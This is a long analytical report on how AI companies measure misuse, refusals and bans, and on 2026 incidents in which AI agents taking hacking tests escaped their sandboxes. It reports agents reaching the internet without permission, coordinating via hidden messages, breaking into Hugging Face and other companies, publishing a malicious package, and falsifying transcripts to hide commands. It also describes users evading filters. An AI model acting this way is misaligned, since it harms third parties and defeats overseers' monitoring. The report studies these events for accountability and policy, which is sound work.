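OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which the effect of a refusal is partly visible. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's videos and cartoons online. No video had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on one site had 108.

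The user's intent was certain, which is rare, but the refusal prevented little harm because the user had a substitute and the campaign failed anyway. A better plan might have reached more people, but by the user's own account, social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Substitution is often only partial, which the yes-or-no version of the formula doesn't account for. Anthropic's report describes a researcher in an unsupported country who was planning work on a dangerous form of bird flu. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked that kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. The company judges that these provided mostly clerical help. When a blocked person falls back on a worse tool, the averted harm is the difference between the harm they could have done with the better tool and the harm they could do with the worse one.

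In other cases the substitute was another company's model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, stopped trying to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic can credit Fable's safeguards with preventing further copying from Fable, but the harm averted across the industry depends on how much Zhipu copied from the other two models.

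### Measuring what got through

Social media companies had the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. Facebook disabled about 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2019. It attributed the rise to automated attempts to open large numbers of accounts at once. Facebook estimated that about 5% of active accounts were fake in both quarters, so the problem for users stayed about the same size even though the number of disabled accounts nearly doubled.

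Meta, Facebook's parent company, therefore publishes an estimate of prevalence, which is the share of all views that were views of content that breaks its rules:

**prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views**

YouTube adopted a similar measure, the violative view rate, in 2021. It estimated that in the last quarter of 2020, 0.16% to 0.18% of views were of videos that broke its rules. Both companies draw a random sample of views and ask reviewers to judge what people saw. The sample includes content that no filter or user had flagged, so it can reveal what the safeguards missed.

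Suppose reviewers check 100,000 of a platform's 10 billion views and find 50 violations. Prevalence is 0.05%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.04% to 0.06%, so the platform can estimate that people saw violating content 4 to 6 million times, which it couldn't do from a count of removals.

A 2021 dispute over hate speech on Facebook shows how much such measures can differ. Facebook said that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. The Wall Street Journal then published an internal estimate that the company was removing only 3–5% of hate speech, measured by views. Both figures could be true. If a platform removes 4,000 of 100,000 hateful posts and finds 3,880 of them before users report them, it has detected 97% of what it removed but left 96,000 posts online. Facebook replied that prevalence mattered more than removals because the company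 can also reduce harm by showing a post to fewer people. This is a sound reason to prefer prevalence, but it does not justify advertising the 97% figure.

A company can lower prevalence by narrowing its rules, even if nobody posts differently. Reviewers' mistakes can also greatly distort the figure when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 2 of every 10,000 harmless views as violations, about 20 of the 50 violations in the example are errors. The accounting firm EY audited Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, but an audit of the calculations does not show whether the rules cover the right things.

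Random samples are least useful for the gravest harms. If one view in 10 million shows instructions for a serious attack, a sample of 100,000 views has about a 1% chance of including any. Meta gives only an upper limit on prevalence for some rare categories, such as terrorism. Prevalence also weights every view equally. A low figure may mean that the safeguards work or that few people post such material. To estimate averted harm, a platform would still need a baseline, which it could get by introducing a new filter in stages, as The Gambia did with hepatitis B vaccine.

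An AI company could publish a similar figure by sampling conversations at random and reporting how often its model gave help that its rules prohibit. For rare dangers, it could sample suspicious conversations more heavily and correct for that when calculating the total. Some business customers use services that keep no record of conversations, so the company could not sample those. Anthropic found that the operator of one reseller platform was using such a service to hide what its customers asked.

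### Refusal rates

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It means little without information about what the requests were, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Evaluators therefore need both the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it refuses by mistake.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million biology questions, and 1,000 of them come from people planning harm. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the harmless ones will block 950 harmful questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked questions will have come from someone planning harm. A stricter filter that stops 99% of the harmful questions and 3% of the harmless ones would block another 40 harmful questions, along with about 200,000 more from students, doctors and researchers.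 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 40 could lead to, which neither rate measures.

Laboratory tests can hide this trade-off because test sets often contain about as many harmful questions as harmless ones. In such a set, 99% of the questions the first filter blocked would be harmful.

High refusal rates also give less protection against people who keep trying. If a model refuses 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, which is a very good result by the usual measure, but the lab found techniques that worked and used them in a much larger campaign.

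Sometimes a filter can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Two researchers in Anthropic's report used Claude to study and redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The biology filter let most of this work through by design, because it mainly restricts information that would help novices make known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect intent in such research and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. A better refusal rate would not have helped, because the danger of an answer depended on who received it.

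### What company threat reports add

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports on particular people or groups who misused their models. Unlike the totals, these reports describe what the users were trying to do, which tools they used, and sometimes what happened after the ban.

They also show that a "disrupted" operation may already have done serious damage. In September 2026 Anthropic described criminals who had used Claude while stealing more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. It also found a network of dating apps whose customers thought they were talking to people. In two weeks, over 4,700 invented personas run by Claude talked with at least 25,000 users, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Both cases are incidents as this report uses the term, and the bans can only have prevented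 what the same people would have done with Claude afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to judge uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, and that their operators were using AI to speed up old methods rather than gaining new offensive capabilities. Anthropic, which judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, was more alarmed 11 months later. It said that individuals were running hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The two judgements are compatible, because models improved between the reports and the cases differ. But Anthropic's baseline is its own estimate of what attackers could have done in 2025, and it would be more convincing with examples of similar groups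 that attempted the same thing without AI.

OpenAI's February 2026 report has more direct evidence. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI reasonably concluded that audience size mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison doesn't show whether tweets written by a person would have done better or worse, and AI may still have saved the user time.

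OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns on a published six-step scale based on how far the material spread. Outsiders can check some of this because posts and view counts are public. The impact of scams is harder to check. OpenAI estimated that one network in Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not confirm their claims. The FBI had issued its own warning about another scam, in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money.

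The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse, and OpenAI called one set of its cases "a limited snapshot". A separate analysis by Anthropic covered 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, when it banned well over a million accounts in total. Readers can learn from such a set how attackers behave, but not how common attacks are.

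A company may also choose to publish cases that serve its interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that appeared to come from China. One spread complaints that data centres raise electricity prices. The other criticised US technology policy and had links to accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI builds data centres and was itself a target. It gave the activity the lowest impact rating and reported that most posts drew little or no response, but still called the operation a cause for concern. The evidence that the campaigns existed may be good, but it doesn't show that they were more important than the cases OpenAI left out.

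One figure in Anthropic's report comes closer to having a denominator. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biology research projects, most ordinary civilian science. A reader who saw only the five case studies might have assumed that such institutions used Claude mainly for dangerous work.

### Bans that came after the answer

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Some received detailed answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI employees said high school biology students could have followed some of the instructions. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to. CybersecAsia's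 *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that outside experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

The users already had their answers when they were suspended, though a count of banned accounts would make these suspensions look like successes. The bans may have prevented further help, which could matter a great deal to a person who gets stuck at a later step.

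It is also unclear from the reporting how much harm the answers made possible. Some of the users may have been testing the system, and experts disagree about how much a chatbot adds to what people can already find. An attacker also needs more than an accurate answer. The exchanges are best described as near misses of unknown severity. The public learned of them from journalists rather than from OpenAI's threat reports.

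The Decoder also repeats the newspaper's report that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The example of the 200,000 harmless questions shows that this concern is legitimate. OpenAI could have made the decision easier to judge by publishing how many legitimate requests a stricter filter would have blocked and how many dangerous answers it would have stopped.

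A ban can also fail because the person comes back. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 after its abuse detection systems identified it, but did not alert the Canadian police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the person's second account only after the police had named the attacker. The original detection was correct, but the ban did not keep the person off the service. The second account does not prove that ChatGPT contributed to the killings, and nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented them.

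OpenAI later described its procedures in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It also says it tries to find a banned user's other accounts and stop new ones. The description contains no numbers, so readers can't tell how many cases staff review, how many they refer to the police or how often banned users return.

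Anthropic has reported its own failures of this kind. In May 2026, its filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The company traced the request to a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and banned the accounts behind it. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer also built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results. A count would include the blocked application and the bans, but not the fact that the research continued.

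### What a useful report would contain

Companies could supply most of the missing information without naming users or revealing how their filters work.

| Field | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Bans by reason, such as violence, fraud, unsupported region or failed identity check | How many bans concern serious harm |
| Active accounts and total requests in the same period | Whether violations are becoming more common |
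| Estimated number of separate people or networks | How far repeat sign-ups inflate the total |
| Changes to rules and detection methods, with dates | Whether a rise reflects new enforcement |
| Error rate in a random sample of bans and refusals | How many innocent users the safeguards affect |
| Prohibited help found in a random sample of conversations | What the safeguards miss |
| Time from the first prohibited answer to the ban | Whether the safeguard acted before or after the user got help |
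| Known returns and moves to other services | How much substitution reduces the benefit |
| For serious cases, a range for uplift and the baseline behind it | How much harm the block may have averted |

The uplift field will remain the least certain, and companies should keep its estimates separate from the counts. Outside reviewers with access like PCLOB's could check a random sample of the serious cases and report how often they agreed with the company.

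The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish moderation figures in a standard format, which suits social networks better than chatbots. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the law applies to, and the company says the templates do not always fit. Regulators could write a version for AI models that covers prohibited answers as well as removed content.

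Some of these fields would cost money, since random samples need trained reviewers, and sampling also raises privacy questions. A breakdown of bans by reason should cost little, because Anthropic needs to know why it closed an account in order to decide an appeal. It reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in early 2026.

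## The AI testing incidents of 2026 and what re-running them showed

Threat reports describe what customers did with a company's AI models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had to explain what their models did when no customer was involved. During tests of hacking ability, models from all three companies broke into the computers of outside organisations. The incidents had real victims and were also near misses for something worse. Investigators could re-run them, which is not possible with a plane crash.

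### OpenAI's disclosure

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models were taking a hacking test, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. They found a way out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them pass.

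OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traces the events back to May. An agent here is one running copy of a model that can take actions on a computer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
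| 4–8 July | Agents crash the software store, and staff repair and rebuild it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff connect them to the break-in |

The events before 11 July were near misses for the break-in, and OpenAI had a record of them. But the managers who dealt with the July crash did not know what the messages meant, so they fixed the technical faults and restarted the tests. As with United's 1974 warning about Dulles, the people who had seen the danger did not decide what to do next.

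At Hugging Face, the agents obtained some private data and the credentials to several systems. They also gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. That is a personal judgement, and nobody has published an estimate of the probability of a worse outcome, of the kind the NRC calculates for reactors. Throughout, the agents were trying to pass a test, which limited the damage they had reason to do.

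### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents involving six runs. The testing company Irregular had built all the exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

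- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database of customer records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

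Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

The second incident could have been worse, because ordinary programmers who installed the package might have lost passwords too. Anthropic believes that all 15 computers belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, and the library removed the package within an hour. But the package's name was new, so few other people would have had a reason to download it.

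In August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts (records of everything a model wrote and did during a run) that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to an assessment Anthropic published in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

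Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four do not include a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

### Events that nobody reported

A voluntary system like the ASRS would probably have received no reports of Anthropic's incidents before July, because nobody had noticed them. An AI developer can search for such events because it keeps transcripts. The number it finds depends on the search:

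**incidents found = incidents × share of records searched × share of those recognised**

The first search left out a batch of records. The second covered far more and recognised all four known incidents, but four cases are a weak test. A search that recognised only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. People who design a search after studying four cases are also likely to build one that catches those four.

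Anthropic could test the scan better by hiding several hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the real transcripts and counting how many the scan finds. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be a weaker test. Even if reviewers read a million and found no incidents, there could still be up to about 1,400 among the other 471 million.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions milder events, in which models exploited various mistakes in the setup of the company's internal tests without compromising any outside system. Some of these may have been near misses, but the company does not say how many there were or describe them individually.

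Missing the January incident may have had serious consequences. The model had reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model later used. If someone had read the January transcript and closed that route, the later break-in would probably not have happened the way it did.

Irregular also ran tests for other companies. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular exercise in May because of the same security problems. An early warning from Anthropic might therefore have protected those companies too.

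Irregular told the AI companies about the problems in late July, but Google confirmed its three incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google had not disclosed them because it considered them cases of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google did contact the affected companies. Whether or not the law required a public report, a company that discloses only misalignment will leave out real intrusions that it attributes to other causes.

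Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, criticised Anthropic for looking for incidents only after a rival's disclosure. In a letter on 2 September, he wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic largely supported this point in its August account, where it acknowledged that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside companies. Once it looked, Anthropic acted quickly, stopping its hacking tests on the first day, identifying three incidents by the second and publishing them within a week. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said whether those three were the only ones, which was a reasonable concern given the fourth incident.

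### Running an incident again

AI developers can come close to re-running an incident by giving the model the transcript up to a chosen moment and letting it continue from there. The model may act differently each time, so repeated runs show how likely each outcome was. Developers can also change one detail to see whether it matters. Investigators of the Flight 514 crash could not put the same crew back in the cockpit repeatedly to see how often they would descend too early.

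In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of still attacking after 100 actions and a 6% chance after 500. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack could have gone on indefinitely.

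Google gave a similar reassurance that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. Three cases are better evidence than one, but outsiders would need results from repeated runs to know how reliably Gemini stops.

Re-running the attack by Opus 4.7 helped show which safeguards could have prevented it. The model had recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Anthropic added different pieces of information to the transcript and measured how often the model kept interacting with the company's systems.

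| Information added | Runs in which the model continued |
|---|---:|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading pages or data. A clear prohibition had a large effect, unlike more evidence that the company was real, which made almost no difference. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to tell models what they must not touch, which takes very little effort.

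An instruction at the start of a long test may not be enough, though. In re-runs of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to a failure in how people had set up the tests than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access, and much of the time it described the real systems as simulated in its written reasoning.

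Further experiments undermined this explanation for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real. At one point, the model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. It consistently dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet.

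In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The first explanation was incomplete. None of these break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, but an open connection does not explain why the models attacked what they found there.

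Anthropic also identified a preventive measure that it had dropped. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that something could not be done. The company had little evidence that these tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now calls a mistake.

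This is a small example of the preparedness paradox, because a safeguard with no visible benefit was easy to give up. But Anthropic could still estimate the safeguard's effect by going back to a midpoint in the training of Mythos 5 and training another version with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The comparison relies on simulated scenarios and an AI grader, and the new tasks were not identical to the ones Anthropic had dropped, so it gives only a rough idea of what the original safeguard would have achieved.

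### Testing newer models in a replica

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran its other models through them from the beginning. The first gave the model a hacking task it could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The second used ordinary programming tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its test environment.

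| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted escape in the programming tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs of the hacking task. If that means 150 for each model, chance could shift each figure by up to about 8 percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is much too large to be due to chance.

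Whether the newest models are safer also depends on which older model they are compared with. They did far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking task, but no better than Opus 4.7, which had caused what Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the first three incidents. The programming tasks show a clearer improvement over older models.

A third replica was a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in. None of the eight models attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that could be won by cheating, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. The difference is good evidence that this kind of training can cause such attacks, although it does not prove that the training caused the one at Hugging Face.

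The percentages don't measure the chance of an incident in normal use. In every hacking-task run that included a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model might be more careful in a situation it considered real. It might also recognise a test and behave better because of it, so the percentages could be too high or too low. The AI system that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages.

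Also, no one knows how often such situations arise outside a replica. Suppose one task in 10,000 cannot be completed within its limits but gives the model a way to get around them. Among 100,000 tasks there would be ten such cases, and a model that does severe harm in 31% of them would do so in about three. If the rate were one task in 100, it would do so in about 310.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their current safeguards over records of the incidents and found that most, but not all, would have flagged or blocked the models' behaviour. The companies already knew about these cases, so the safeguards may do worse against a new kind of incident. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check one of the cases. A safeguard that only raises an alarm also needs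 someone to respond. At OpenAI, a team noticed the agents' messages in May, but this did not lead to an adequate response.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the behaviour of its agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

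OpenAI said the search for test answers was a main reason for the attack, whereas METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hiding the answers more securely would address the first motive but not the second.

METR also found that agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence, but a search that relies only on transcripts could miss a model that had. Comparing the transcripts with network logs that models cannot alter would make such a search more reliable.

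METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to exclude the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so METR could not examine why the warning in May had gone unheeded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise.

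The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB faces less of this problem because it doesn't need an invitation from an airline or the FAA to investigate a crash.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader in some ways. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But the public may still not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which dealt with a different question, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

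According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar events and to remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Searching the data would show whether there had been earlier near misses, and removing parts of it could help identify their cause.

### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused outside companies' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training.

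These pauses are better evidence than statements of concern that the companies took the danger seriously, because delaying a new model can lose a company money and customers. They also left a record of what each company stopped, why, and what it changed before restarting. However, OpenAI did not publish the cost. It was also preparing for the greater abilities of its next model, Astra, so some of the new precautions may not have been a response to the incident.

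The cost of a pause does not show how much harm it prevented. If no similar incident follows, it will be unclear whether the pause was the reason, just as it was unclear on 1 January 2000 whether Y2K repairs had prevented major failures. OpenAI could provide better evidence by running the model behind the Hugging Face attack in sealed copies of the old and new test environments, then publishing how often it escaped from each.

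## Laws and proposals for reporting AI near misses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely decided for themselves what to disclose about the 2026 break-ins and when. In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

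California and the European Union require AI developers to report some incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mostly cover events that have done grave harm, so developers do not have to report most near misses.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), came into force in January 2026. New York and Illinois then adopted almost the same definition of a reportable event in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

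- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
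- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Deception is the only item on the list that a developer must report before any harm occurs, so it is the only kind of near miss the state laws cover. Under these laws, the developer of the world's most capable model would not have to report the theft of its weights unless the theft led to an injury. A developer would probably not have to report an AI-run cyberattack that did $900 million in damage but hurt nobody, either.

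The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta summarise these as events that lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
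| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| What others learn | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty on developers to share lessons routinely |
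| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only some deception | Not in the Act's definition |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a developer could argue that it has not discovered one until its investigation is over. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting part of the RAISE Act, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois has a similar rule. The New York and Illinois rules are better suited to preventing delays like the one in Australia, where OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first.

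All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule doesn't cover near misses that don't qualify as critical safety incidents.

The public can't request individual reports in any of the three states. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and it could show no incidents for 2026 if developers decided that none of the year's break-ins met the definition. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

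### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face break-in

At the same hearing, on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about the parts of the definition that require harm, because there were no reported injuries and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

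It is more doubtful whether the part about deception applies. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR later found that agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts. Whether this made the incident reportable depends on whether the agents were trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

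METR published that finding 16 days after Snow spoke, so Snow may not have known about it. A spokesperson for the agency told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not address the agents' deception. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack.

The warnings in May were probably even further below the threshold, since the agent that reached the internet had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. Anthropic's break-ins probably would not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt and the company found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence.

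In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the company had to report the hack, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Europe's vaguer rule has so far led to more questions from the agency that receives the reports than California's more precise rule has, though a less cooperative company could have used its vagueness to justify not reporting.

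The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law's reporting threshold is too high for that purpose, because it let OpenAI withhold a formal report on one of the most informative incidents of the year.

### US federal steps

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its models have broken into someone's computers. Fischer and Presta explain that prosecutors would also struggle to use the main federal hacking law, because they would have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Better controls could help the companies notice near misses, but other developers would learn from these only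 if someone shared the results.

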